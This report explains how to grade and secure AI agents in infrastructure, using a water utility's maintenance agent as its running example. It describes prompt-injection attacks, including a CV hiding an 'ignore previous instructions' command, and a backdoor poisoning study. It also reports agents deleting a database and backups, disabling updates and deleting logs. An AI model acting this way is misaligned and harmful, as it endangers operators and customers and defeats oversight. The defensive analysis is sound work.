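CISA and its partners tell operators who are deciding whether to use AI to consider first whether an established capability meets the need. They give the fictional example of a system meant to predict failures of an industrial generator 30 days ahead. The owner must protect the collected data in transit and in storage and log any access or changes. Data collection must use no more than 80% of network bandwidth. Alerts must include enough context to act on, and false alarms must be rare. The project succeeds if it cuts downtime by 25%, cuts maintenance costs by 15%, and raises overall equipment effectiveness by 10%.

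Writing down such thresholds before buying anything is a good habit because it gives the owner a reason to stop. However, the case is incomplete as a model for grading because the only risk it covers is that the owner replaces equipment too early. The worse outcome is a generator that fails without warning after engineers have stopped their own inspections because the system showed no problem, and the case sets no limit on missed failures. "Rare" also needs a number. Suppose an operator has 200 generators and two will fail within 30 days. A model that catches both but also flags 5% of the healthy ones gives about ten false warnings, so only one warning in six is real. Elsewhere in the document, the agencies do tell operators to compare false alarms with the base rate of real faults.

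They also distinguish passive systems, whose recommendations can go through the plant's existing process for approving changes, from active systems, which influence control directly. With an active system, problems can escalate before operators notice them, so the time to notice can be longer than the time until harm, as in the inequality above.

### Where the law draws the line

The grade a utility gives an AI system can differ from the system's legal category, and the utility needs to know both. Under the European Union's AI Act, a system can be "high-risk" if it is part of a product that already needs safety approval, such as a rail system or cableway. It can also qualify if its use appears in Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity.

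The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since July, postponed the obligations for Annex III uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems already in use by the new dates get a further reprieve. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that an Annex III system in use before the December date is exempt unless its design changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030. The regulation extends the reprieve to every later copy of the same type and model, so a vendor that sells one unit in November 2027 could go on selling the unchanged product for years.

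The regulation also redefined a safety component as a component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, or one whose failure endangers people or property. The accompanying explanation excludes systems meant solely for user assistance, efficiency or automation, and lets the provider determine the purpose. A vendor's "efficiency tool" label is therefore a poor reason for an operator to scrutinize a system less if it controls something dangerous.

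The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), published in May before the new definition took effect, explain how this applies to infrastructure. They would count a system as a safety component only if it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm, and they list six ways of doing so, including detecting a need for maintenance that may lead directly to physical harm if ignored. A water-pressure sensor that uses AI is high-risk, and so is a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water. Tools that only inform or optimise are not high-risk, and assessors should take account of any backup that would prevent the harm. The category covers only operators that a member state has formally designated as critical.

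The boundary of the high-risk category is hard to find in practice. On the European Commission's page of examples, a tool that predicts maintenance needs for gas pipelines falls outside it because the existing safety systems keep working independently. A system that warns a power-grid control centre of a coming outage also falls outside. Yet McCann FitzGerald lists anomaly detection that supports monitoring of grid stability as high-risk, and an operator could describe the same product as either outage warning or anomaly detection. The guidelines are not binding, according to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The Commission plans to adopt a final version of the guidelines by the end of 2026, according to the vendor Secure Privacy (2026).

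A memorandum from the US president's budget office, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), defines federal agencies' use of AI as "high-impact" when the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. AI used for safety-critical functions of critical infrastructure counts as high-impact unless an official explains in writing why a particular use does not. Agencies must test a high-impact system before deployment, have someone outside the development team review an impact assessment, monitor the system, train its operators, and stop using it if they can't comply. Short, limited pilots are exempt, and an agency's chief AI officer can waive individual requirements in writing.

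The two approaches treat human approval differently. Several European examples fall outside the high-risk category because the system only informs an operator, who makes the decision. Under Vought's memorandum, a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. The American test is safer for grading because it depends on how far the decision really rests on the output, which a hurried approval changes very little. However, it applies much less widely and does not bind a private or municipal water company.

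### The water utility's agent in three versions

The utility could deploy its agent in three ways. In each, the agent receives a copy of the alarms and has no access to the controllers. Urgent alarms still go straight to the control room, and separate instruments measure chlorine and pressure.

| What the agent does | What it can read and change | Worst credible outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
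| Summarises alarms | Reads the alarm copy, changes nothing | An omitted alarm delays a repair until the planner checks the full list | Low |
| Drafts orders for approval | Also reads equipment records and contractors' notes, writes to a queue of drafts | The planner approves an order that switches off the wrong pump | Medium |
| Issues orders alone | Reads the same material, sends orders to crews | Overnight orders take the main and standby pumps out of service, and a district loses pressure | High |

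The low grade for summaries is justified only while the planner keeps looking at the full list. If the utility removes the list from the screen, or the planner stops opening it, the planner won't see any alarm the summary omits. The utility could check for this by leaving a harmless test alarm out of the summary once a month and seeing whether anyone notices.

Drafting gets a medium grade because a mistake by the agent causes harm only if the planner also misses it. For this check to be independent, the planner must see the current state of the pumps as well as the agent's explanation of the order, since a persuasive explanation may repeat the original mistake. The contractors' notes also let outsiders influence the drafts, which they could not do in the first version.

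An agent that issues orders on its own is high-grade even though a human crew does the work. A crew at one pumping station may have no way of knowing that another order has just disabled the pump it relies on. Water that entered the pipes during a loss of pressure may also reach customers before anyone spots the error. The utility could lower the grade to medium by requiring the control room to check every shutdown against live plant data before authorising it. It could also let the agent issue orders for grass-cutting and repainting while a person issues every order that affects disinfection, pressure or protective equipment. The orders reserved for a person are close to the safety decisions that the nine agencies would keep away from language models.

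In Europe, even a utility with critical status could probably treat the summarising version as informational and outside the high-risk category. The status of the drafting version may depend on whether it detects maintenance needs that bear directly on physical safety. The utility could fairly argue that it does not, because chlorine and pressure have separate instruments, by analogy with the gas pipeline. For the version that acts alone, the utility could argue that automation is not a safety function, but the definition also covers components whose failure endangers people, and a court might well apply that part. All three versions would fall outside the category at a smaller utility without critical status, even though its customers also drink the water. If a US federal agency ran the waterworks, the drafting version might already count as high-impact, because its drafts would be a principal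 basis for the planner's decisions.

### How grading goes wrong

A correct grade can become wrong without anyone making a decision about it. Suppose the utility first uses the agent only for summaries. In March it lets the agent close duplicate alarms, and in July it lets it set priorities. In November, with the planner on leave, a manager allows the agent to issue any order costing less than £500. Each step saves time and looks minor, but the agent now issues orders alone under a low grade. The spending limit offers little protection, because an order to switch off the wrong pump takes only an hour of labour and so falls below it. The remedy is to attach the list of permissions to the grade, so that any addition to the list triggers a review of the grade. Vought likewise requires agencies to plan to reassess a system after significant modifications, including changes to its scope or purpose.

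Organizations also face pressure to lower a system's grade when the higher grade is expensive to comply with. Federal agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply the required practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that a few appear to have missed the deadline. The Department of Energy reclassified two Microsoft Copilot tools at Oak Ridge National Laboratory from high-impact to not high-impact, which exempted them from the requirements. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with an AI-powered records system. The new grades may be right, since an office assistant is often not the principal basis for anything dangerous. But a downgrade made around a compliance deadline deserves a written reason, based on a change in the system or its use, or on an error in the first assessment.

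Some AI is never graded because it arrives inside a product the operator already owns. An update to the utility's alarm viewer might add a feature that ranks alarms and hides the lowest-ranked ones. Nobody would have considered the worst credible outcome, because nobody applied to deploy an AI system. The US memorandum is little help here because its definition of an AI system excludes common commercial products with embedded AI, such as word processors.

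CISA and its partners deal with this through purchasing. They note that some industrial devices now come with built-in AI that may need an internet connection, and they want operators to secure the following from vendors:

- a contract that spells out the AI features in the product, and a list of software components that shows how the AI is embedded and where its models run
- notice when the vendor finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action
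- a policy on whether the vendor may train models on the plant's data, and where that data goes
- an answer on whether the product can work on site, without a constant connection to the vendor
- conditions for switching AI features on and off, with the operator in control

The last of these matters most for the alarm viewer, because if new features arrive switched off, the utility can evaluate the ranking before anyone depends on it. A small utility may lack the bargaining power to get such terms from a large supplier, but it can at least read the release notes and test each update away from the live plant.

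Even when each use of a model is graded correctly, the grades can understate the combined risk, and this error is hard to see. Suppose the utility uses one model for alarm summaries, customer calls, laboratory reports, stock orders and shift notes, and grades each use as low because staff could take over for a day. If the five tools failed independently, each 1% of the time, all five would be down together for 0.01⁵, or one ten-billionth, of the time. If the shared model causes all those failures, the tools are down together 1% of the time, which is more than three and a half days a year. The same few staff would then have to take over all five jobs, perhaps during a burst main, when calls and alarms both peak.

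A faulty model update can be harder to notice than an outage. For example, the updated model might read "LP" in an alarm as "low priority" when the engineers meant "low pressure". Its summaries would then leave those alarms out, and a drafting tool built on the model would put the repairs at the bottom of the queue. If a second AI tool checked the drafts using the same model, it would probably misread "LP" too and miss the error.

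RAND is working with the UK's AI Security Institute on a way to monitor this kind of dependence across infrastructure, using detailed evidence from the energy and water sectors. Its researchers worry that reliance on a few vendors, loss of staff skills and the risk of failures spreading between connected systems can build up gradually and stay hidden until something breaks. Their framework distinguishes how exposed an organisation is to AI, what makes it fragile, and how mature its measures for coping with failure are. It is meant for policymakers and regulators as well as operators, which matters because no single utility can see how many of its neighbours, or its electricity supplier, use the same model.

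The utility can keep an internal register of models alongside its register of uses. Most of the information can come from the inventory that CISA and its partners recommend, which covers AI components and everything that relies on them. The utility then grades each model by what would happen if all its uses failed in the same hour, or made the same mistake for a week. A model with five low-grade uses may itself be graded medium or high. If so, the utility needs stronger evidence about the model, a different model for some of the jobs, or enough trained people to do them by hand.

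## Applying the ordinary security controls first

The water utility's register of models is also its first security control, because the utility can't protect a system it has forgotten about. The other ordinary controls are separate accounts, limited permissions, divided networks, protected keys and files, logs and supplier contracts. An operator should start with these, since an ordinary break-in is often easier than tricking the model.

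The main official advice on applying ordinary security controls to AI agents is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. Australia's national cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) wrote it with CISA and four other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. NCSC-NZ, the New Zealand co-author, released it on 1 May 2026.

### The agencies' advice

The six agencies want organisations to handle AI security within the frameworks they already use, because AI systems run on the same hardware and networks as other software and face many of the same threats. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) has similarly extended its existing controls to language models and agents. The danger is that a security team fills in its usual form for an agent and considers the job done. The agencies concede that rules made for human staff don't always apply to agents.

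They sort the risks into five kinds:

- Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its task needs.
- Design and configuration risks are weaknesses in the set-up, such as checking permissions once at start-up and relying on the answer all day.
- Behaviour risks concern what an agent does with its access. Told to maximise a server's uptime, it might turn off security updates because they force restarts.
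- Structural risks arise from the connections between agents and tools, where one agent's invented answer can become another's starting point.
- Accountability risks appear when several agents contribute to a wrong payment and nobody can tell from scattered logs which one caused it.

Ordinary controls deal well with privilege and configuration, and they help with structure and accountability. They mostly limit the damage from bad behaviour. For example, an agent without permission to change the update settings can't turn updates off, but it may look for another way to avoid a restart.

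The agencies advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. But they also describe approval procedures for high-stakes actions, and end by recommending that organisations begin with low-risk tasks and expand step by step. An operator could therefore read "low-risk" as a limit or as a starting point. It is safer to treat it as a limit until there is evidence for going further. At the utility, summarising alarms would then qualify as low-risk, but drafting work orders, a medium-grade use, would need a written justification.

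A task that sounds harmless can still be dangerous if an agent's permissions are too broad. IT Brew's *AI agents pose a risk to internal systems. Can the government help?* describes an incident at PocketOS, which makes software for automotive businesses. An agent on a routine task encountered mismatched credentials and responded by deleting a live database and its backups. According to the chief executive, the agent had blanket permission to run deletion commands without approval.

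An appendix lists what an organisation needs before it introduces an agent at all. Besides strong authentication and least privilege, the list includes:

- credentials that expire when a job ends
- an isolated environment with encryption and limits on the rate of requests
- checks that messages are recent and unaltered
- management of the risks from third-party components
- an incident plan that staff regularly test

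Most of these controls would be sensible for any important system. One prerequisite is that owners use only components whose risks they fully understand and accept, including any outside effects the components may trigger. This is hard to meet for a language model, because nobody can list everything it might trigger. A realistic substitute is to list everything the model's tools and permissions allow.

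### How an attacker takes over a procurement agent

In the agencies' example of a privilege failure, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with vendors. An attacker compromises one minor tool, then changes contracts and approves payments. The table pairs each step with a control that would have stopped it or made it much harder.

| What happens | Control |
|---|---|
| To reduce friction, the organisation gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts | Least privilege: the agent reads contracts and prepares payments but can't change or approve them |
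| Staff evaluate the permissions only at launch | Permissions that expire, and a fresh check on every request |
| Other agents come to trust its outputs | Each receiving system compares the output with the original record |
| An attacker compromises a low-risk tool in the workflow | An approved list of tools and versions, with regular security checks |
| Through the tool, the attacker inherits the agent's access | A separate account for the tool, limited to the tool's own job |
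| Carefully worded requests get the agent to do things the sender could not | A check on the sender's authority as well as the agent's |
| The attacker changes contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert | Human approval outside the agent, using a credential that works for one payment |
| The logs show a trusted agent at work, which delays detection | Logs that name the original requester and the tool, and alerts on unusual payments |

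The approved list is the weakest of these controls, because an attacker can compromise a tool that is already on it. Least privilege protects the most, since with it in place the attacker could only have prepared payments for a person to review.

Apart from the carefully worded requests, a conventional payment program with the same access would have been open to the same attack, which supports the agencies' case for using existing frameworks. Those requests exploit what security engineers call a "confused deputy", a trusted program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Engineers can check each request in the fixed set that a conventional program accepts, but an agent accepts any sentence. In another of the agencies' examples, an insider asks a patching agent to install an update and also "clean up the firewall logs". The insider lacks permission to delete the logs,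 but the agent has it and deletes them. The remedy is to use ordinary code outside the model to control what each requester may do.

### What ETSI requires and what NIST has finished

ETSI, one of Europe's three official standards organisations, published requirements for many of the same controls about five months before the six agencies released their advice. Its *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) contains 13 principles covering the stages from design to disposal. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standard. Even after adoption, companies have to follow it only where a law or contract requires it.

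The ETSI standard uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. Operators shall keep an inventory of their assets and the connections between them, give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, publish a policy for reporting vulnerabilities, and log system and user actions. They should analyse those logs, use independent security testers and be able to restore a known good state. A company could meet every logging requirement without analysing its logs. ETSI acknowledges that "a higher level of risk will remain" in AI systems even with controls in place.

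The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is further behind. Its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, covers information systems in general, and NIST is preparing "overlays" that adapt it to particular kinds of AI. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, a NIST project page last updated on 20 October 2026, lists five planned overlays, two of them for agents. A September executive order requires federal agencies to call all AI "super intelligence", so the name does not limit the project to very advanced systems. So far the page offers only a concept paper and an annotated outline for predictive AI. For now, a US operator must select controls for an agent from the general catalogue.

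NIST is also applying its broader Cybersecurity Framework to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) came out as a preliminary draft in December 2025, and NIST planned a fuller public draft for 2026.

### Inventory, accounts and permissions

An inventory for an AI system has to include its prompts, model versions, tools and data sources as well as its computers. Purchase records won't reveal an agent that a planner runs on a laptop under a personal login. The six agencies recommend keeping a registry of approved agents, regularly comparing it with the agents actually running, and refusing access to any agent that isn't in it.

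Each agent also needs its own account. NIST's *Back to the Future* reports that people commonly give agents their own passwords, so the records don't show whether the person or the agent acted. Another shortcut is to give agents long-lived keys, which anyone who obtains them can use and which people often leave unprotected in configuration files and logs. Short-lived credentials that work only for the agent that received them reduce both problems.

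Permissions designed for people suit agents badly, even when each agent has its own account. Employers often give staff more access than their jobs require and rely on them to use it sensibly. A planner who can cancel any work order rarely has a reason to cancel more than a few, and works slowly enough to notice a mistake. An agent making ten calls a second could cancel 600 orders in a minute. NIST warns that agents may try many ways to reach a goal, including using forgotten credentials that give them more access than anyone intended.

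Least privilege for an agent therefore means specifying exactly which records it can access, which operations it can perform, when, and at what rate. The drafting version of the utility's agent could read the alarm copy, equipment records and contractors' notes, and add up to 60 drafts an hour to a queue. It could not edit the notes, delete a draft or approve an order, and its credential would expire after each batch. These limits would not stop the agent from drafting a bad order.

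Tight permissions also cause more interruptions, because the agent has to ask whenever it needs something new. NIST compares this with attacks in which criminals send an employee login requests until the employee approves one to make them stop. People who get constant requests from an agent may likewise click "allow" without reading. NIST mentions that a person could approve a plan in advance, leaving fewer decisions to make along the way.

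*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) sets out ten principles for managing AI agents' identities and access. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, the principles give each agent a separate, accountable identity with minimal, temporary access, and they keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not yet fully meet all ten, so a supplier's claim of complete compliance is worth questioning.

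### Networks, secrets and weights

Network rules should let an agent reach only named destinations. For the utility's agent, these are the sources it reads, the draft queue and the model. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes practices that go further, which US agencies published in October 2026 for organisations training or evaluating agents. Under these practices, agents' network traffic goes through a monitored gateway, and organisations assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in the configuration.

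If a supplier hosts the model, the firewall has to allow traffic to that supplier, which receives everything in the prompt. If the firewall can't decrypt that traffic, it can't tell a routine alarm from a map of the pumping stations. The software that assembles the prompt therefore has to leave out whatever the model doesn't need. Passwords and keys should never go into the prompt, because the model may repeat anything in it. The tool that writes to the draft queue can hold the key instead, so the model can call the tool without having the key.

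How an operator protects the weights depends on who has them:

- A utility that rents access to a hosted model has no weights to guard and relies on the supplier's protection.
- A utility that runs a freely downloadable model has no reason to hide the file but must stop anyone from altering it.
- A utility that has trained a model further on its own maintenance records also has to prevent theft, because an attacker may be able to infer some of those records from the model's outputs.

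ETSI requires developers to give confidential weights "proportionate protections", which leaves the strength of those protections to judgement. Developers who offer a model to customers over a network must also protect the model against attacks through that connection. Limiting the rate of requests, for example, makes it harder to reverse engineer the model from its answers.

### Model files and bills of materials

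Before loading a model file, an operator should check that it is the file the publisher released. The usual method is a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. ETSI requires developers to release hashes for the model components they share. The operator should get the hash separately from the file, since an attacker who replaces both on one download page will defeat the check. A matching hash doesn't mean the model is sound, because a model that went wrong in training has a valid hash too. Users of a hosted model usually have no file to check and must rely on the supplier's version label.

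A software bill of materials lists a product's components, so that when one has a flaw, an operator can find out which systems contain it. CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) covers software in general. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) has added a voluntary list for AI, which WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance* (2026) passed on to water utilities in May. The list has seven groups of entries, and for each model it includes the version, producer, hash and lineage (the earlier models it was built from). If researchers find a hidden flaw in a popular model, a utility can check the lineage to see whether its own model descends from it.

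The G7 list has a group of entries for datasets, but naming a dataset reveals little about its contents. Suppose a developer trained a model on ten million web pages and someone had tampered with 200 of them. An entry reading "public web text, 2025" would be accurate but wouldn't help anyone detect the tampering. ETSI requires developers to document where public training data came from and how they used it. It only recommends recording each page's address and time of collection, although developers need those details to check whether the altered pages got in. Even with a complete record, the developer couldn't determine from it what the model had learned from those pages.

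### Flaws that have no patch

Ordinary vulnerability management works by matching versions. A researcher reports a flaw, the flaw gets a public identifier, usually a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number, and the supplier releases a corrected version. Operators look up the identifier to check whether their version is affected and, if it is, install the update. This works for the software around a model, including the code that loads the model file. The G7 list helps by giving each model an identifier that people can look up in vulnerability databases.

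A weakness in the model itself often doesn't fit this process. Suppose the utility's agent sometimes obeys an instruction hidden in a contractor's note. There is no faulty line of code to correct. More training may make the problem rarer without removing it, and may change how the model interprets ordinary alarms. An identifier would still help operators share warnings, but its entry might never list a version that fixes the weakness.

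ETSI allows for this by requiring security updates only "where possible", with contingency plans for when developers can't provide them. If developers can't resolve a threat, they must tell operators, who must tell users. The operator then has to put a control outside the model. The utility could strip contractors' notes from the prompt, or require the planner to read the original note before approving any shutdown. It should keep a list of unresolved weaknesses, with the control that covers each one and a date for checking that the control still works.

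Updating a model can also introduce new problems. Security teams normally install patches quickly, but ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new model and repeat the security tests. An operator can patch the surrounding software at once and keep the old model until the new one passes its tests, but only if the supplier keeps the old version available. If the old model has a serious weakness, the operator may have to switch off the affected feature in the meantime.

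### Logs and supplier contracts

An agent's logs must contain more than a conventional program's. The same request may produce a different action the next time, so investigators need the original output as well as the input. They also need the model version, the documents the agent read, each tool call and the name of whoever made the request. The tools should write their own records, because an agent's account of what it did may be wrong. The six agencies advise denying agents write access to logs and holding any request to delete log entries until a person has reviewed it.

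Complete logs can be too long and repetitive for anyone to use, and they may contain confidential data that needs its own protection. How much to keep is still unsettled. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to study how logging should change for AI, which could lead to a revision of its log-management guide.

Contracts have to cover whatever the operator can't inspect. Besides the terms on embedded AI that CISA and its partners recommend, the utility should ask for notice before the model changes, time to test the replacement, results of the supplier's security tests, help during an incident, and deletion of its data when the contract ends. Under ETSI's standard, an operator that uses a poorly documented model must justify the choice in writing, assess the risk and add controls to reduce it. The lack of another supplier counts as a justification,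 so a reviewer should examine the assessment and the added controls more closely than the justification.

### What a reviewer should ask to see

A written policy is weak evidence that a control works. A reviewer should ask for records and then try the control, using a test copy if a failure could do harm. The checks below are for the drafting version of the utility's agent. For the version that only summarises alarms, a shorter review of the inventory, permissions, network rules and contract may be enough.

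| Control | Evidence to ask for | Check to try |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | A list of models, prompts, tools, accounts and data sources, with an owner for each | Pick a running agent and find it in the list |
| Identity and least privilege | The agent's own account, with a reason and an expiry date for each permission | Use the account to approve an order, which should fail |
| Network separation | The current list of permitted destinations | Try to reach a pump controller and an unlisted website |
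| Secrets and weights | Where keys and weights are, who can copy them, and how long keys last | Search prompts, logs and configuration files for a working key |
| Model files | The publisher's hash and a record of each comparison | Load an altered file, which the system should reject |
| Bill of materials | A current list, including model lineage and datasets, with unknown entries marked | Take a recent flaw and time how long staff need to tell whether it affects them |
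| Vulnerability reporting | A public contact, and the list of unresolved weaknesses with their controls | Send a test report and see who responds |
| Logging | A full record of one order, from alarm to draft | Reconstruct another order from the logs, then try to delete an entry as the agent |
| Supplier contract | The terms on model changes, data use and incidents | Ask for the last notice of a model change and the tests that followed |

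## Finding the failures that ordinary controls miss

The utility's drafting agent could pass every check on the reviewer's list and still put the wrong pump on a work order. Separate accounts and network rules limit what the agent can reach, but they don't show whether its answers are right or who is influencing them. Five features of AI systems allow failures to get past these controls. Each has a counterpart in ordinary engineering, but the usual remedy works poorly on a learned model.

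### Behaviour that nobody wrote down

Engineers guard against missing requirements by tracing each requirement to the code and all the code back to requirements. Zietsman (2026) explains in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* that in Level A aviation software, code that traces to no requirement counts against the developer even if it works correctly.

Engineers can trace a learned model's requirements only as far as its weights. Suppose the utility requires its agent to rank a failing chlorine pump above a blocked filter. An engineer can write and test that requirement, but can't identify which weights carry it out or which requirement a given weight serves. Zietsman quotes a European aviation study of neural networks, which found the link between requirements and implementation to be "statistical rather than deterministic".

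Training data partly specify how an AI system should behave, so the system can fail in situations the data don't cover. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes a Tesla on autopilot that hit a trailer because the system did not recognise it as an obstacle. The trailer was white against a bright sky and rode high off the road. A requirement to avoid obstacles would cover that trailer, but the company's tests had included no case like it.

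Mathematical proof can sometimes replace tracing. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) reports that researchers have proved exact safety properties of a small network for aircraft collision avoidance, but that the computation becomes impractical beyond a few thousand neurons, the units that make up a network. Language models are far larger. Christensen and colleagues cite a review that concluded that no single method is enough at every criticality level, because proof, monitoring and design restrictions each meet only some of the objectives.

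A reviewer should ask for a list of the situations the model has to handle, with the data and tests that cover each one. The utility's list would include types of alarm, makes of equipment, seasons and sensor faults. If its records hold 4,000 examples of blocked filters and three of failed chlorine pumps, the reviewer knows that the agent's behaviour is least certain when a chlorine pump fails. The list should also name outputs the agent must never produce, such as an order to switch off a standby pump while the main pump is out of service.

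### Full coverage from a single test

A toy network with one neuron shows why structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, means so little for a learned model. The network takes a pressure *p* and a temperature *t*, both scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and returns an urgency score:

score = w₁ × p + w₂ × t + b

Here w₁, w₂ and b are numbers set during training. The program reads the two inputs, computes this sum and returns the result, so any test runs every line of its code. The table compares two sets of trained numbers.

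| Trained numbers | Score when p = 0.9 and t = 0.5 | Score when p = 0.9 and t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| w₁ = 2, w₂ = 0, b = −1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| w₁ = 0, w₂ = 2, b = −0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |

The second network ignores pressure. A tester who tries only the first pair of inputs gets the expected score from both networks and 100% coverage of the code. Modified condition/decision coverage, the stricter measure used for critical aviation software, doesn't help either, because the code contains no decisions to examine. In a conventional program that ignored pressure, a reader could see that the condition was missing.

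A real network repeats this sum many times, with a simple operation after each one. In most of the networks that Pei and colleagues tested, one randomly chosen input also ran all the code, but it activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. They proposed measuring "neuron coverage" instead, the share of neurons whose output exceeds a threshold in at least one test.

They also built a tool that looks for errors by comparing several networks trained for the same job. It alters an input little by little until the networks disagree, while trying to activate more neurons. A disagreement means at least one network is probably wrong, so testers don't have to work out the right answer to every test in advance. The tool found thousands of errors in 15 networks, at about one a second on a laptop. One driving network turned left correctly at a bend, but turned right into the guardrail when the same picture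 was slightly darker.

The comparison between networks was more useful than the coverage figure. Sun, Huang and colleagues explain in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks* that a few inputs from the training data can bring neuron coverage to 100%. Their stricter criteria, published in 2019 with researchers from Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, adapt the aviation rule. For one criterion, testers look for two inputs that switch one feature in a layer without changing the rest of that layer, and check whether a feature in the next layer switches too. Even from this, testers learn little about the conditions the system will meet in use. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) warns that inputs designed to fool a network are spread throughout the space that such criteria divide up, while natural examples are very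 sparse.

A reviewer should accept coverage figures for the code that assembles the prompt and files the orders, but give them almost no weight for the model. Better evidence for the model would include how many of the listed situations the tests reached, what testers found when they compared the agent's priorities with those of a simple rule or an unrelated model, and how they explained the disagreements.

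### Text that works as an instruction

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection, an old attack on databases. Programs query many databases in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written website builds its query by pasting in whatever a visitor types. If the visitor types a surname followed by a command to delete the customer list, the database may run the command. A parameterised query prevents this by sending the database a fixed command with a blank in it and supplying the visitor's text separately. The database can then only treat that text as a surname to look up, even if it contains a command.

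In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explained why this remedy has no equivalent for language models. The example is a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides text in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model receives the recruiter's request and the CV as one stretch of text and predicts what comes next, with no separate channel in which text can only be data.

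Developers can make attacks harder by training a model to give priority to the operator's instructions or by marking outside text as data. David C is more sceptical of filters that look for known phrases, because attackers can reword an instruction in endless ways. *ResumeShield* (2026), a study of CV screening, points out that a second language model used to check the text may be vulnerable to the same attack. The study considers retraining a model to separate instructions from data the best-supported approach, but a company that rents a hosted model can't retrain it.

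Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, give a mathematical reason to doubt that better training can ever guarantee safety. They ask how well anyone could tell, from the numbers inside a model, whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If both sources are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

½ × (1 − TV),

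where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the numbers from the two sources look identical and 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98, even the best possible detector is wrong 1% of the time. For single words some overlap is certain, because "stop" starts out as the same numbers whether the operator or a contractor wrote it. Deeper in the network, where the context has changed those numbers, Pant and colleagues assume an overlap and don't prove it. Their result therefore rules out a guarantee under that assumption but allows a very low error rate. It also doesn't apply to systems in which something outside the model decides which actions to allow.

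A low error rate may still be too high when an attacker can keep trying. A contractor who files two job notes a week, for example, has about a hundred attempts a year. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) cites figures for Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model, in coding tasks. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, a hundred attempts would succeed at least once about 99% of the time, so some tasks probably resisted well while others failed under repeated attempts. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer should still ask how many attempts any reported success rate is based on.

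David C recommends judging the possible damage as if the attacker had direct access to the agent's tools. If the utility's agent only drafted orders, a malicious contractor could fill the queue with plausible ones, and the planner would have to spot them. If the agent issued orders alone, the contractor could send a crew to switch off a pump. David C concludes that a language model may not suit the task if the system's security cannot tolerate the remaining risk. The utility would have to conclude this about the third version unless something outside the model could stop the order.

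### Tampering during training

Software suppliers have long had to guard against back doors hidden in their code. Reviewers can search for the lines responsible and delete them to remove the back door. An attacker can also plant a back door in an AI model by poisoning, which means slipping misleading documents into its training data. The model then behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, such as an unusual phrase, and there are no lines of code for reviewers to find.

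Developers used to think large models were somewhat harder to poison, since an attacker who needed a fixed percentage of the training data would have to write an enormous amount. Researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, a British AI research centre, tested that assumption in what Anthropic called the largest poisoning study to date. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the data. Each document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, then a trigger phrase and several hundred random word fragments. The attack aimed to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw the trigger.

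The attack did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but it worked with 250 at every model size. Souly and colleagues measured its effect by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. They counted an attack as successful if perplexity rose by 50, and the trigger raised it by more than 200. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data, or about 420,000 tokens (words or parts of words). At the 0.1% share used in earlier experiments, an attacker would have had to supply 260 million tokens.

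The researchers chose gibberish, a mild form of harm, because they could measure it without further training. They did not test whether the back door would survive post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into an assistant or agent. Continued training on clean data slowly weakened a different back door they planted, which switched the model's output from English to German.

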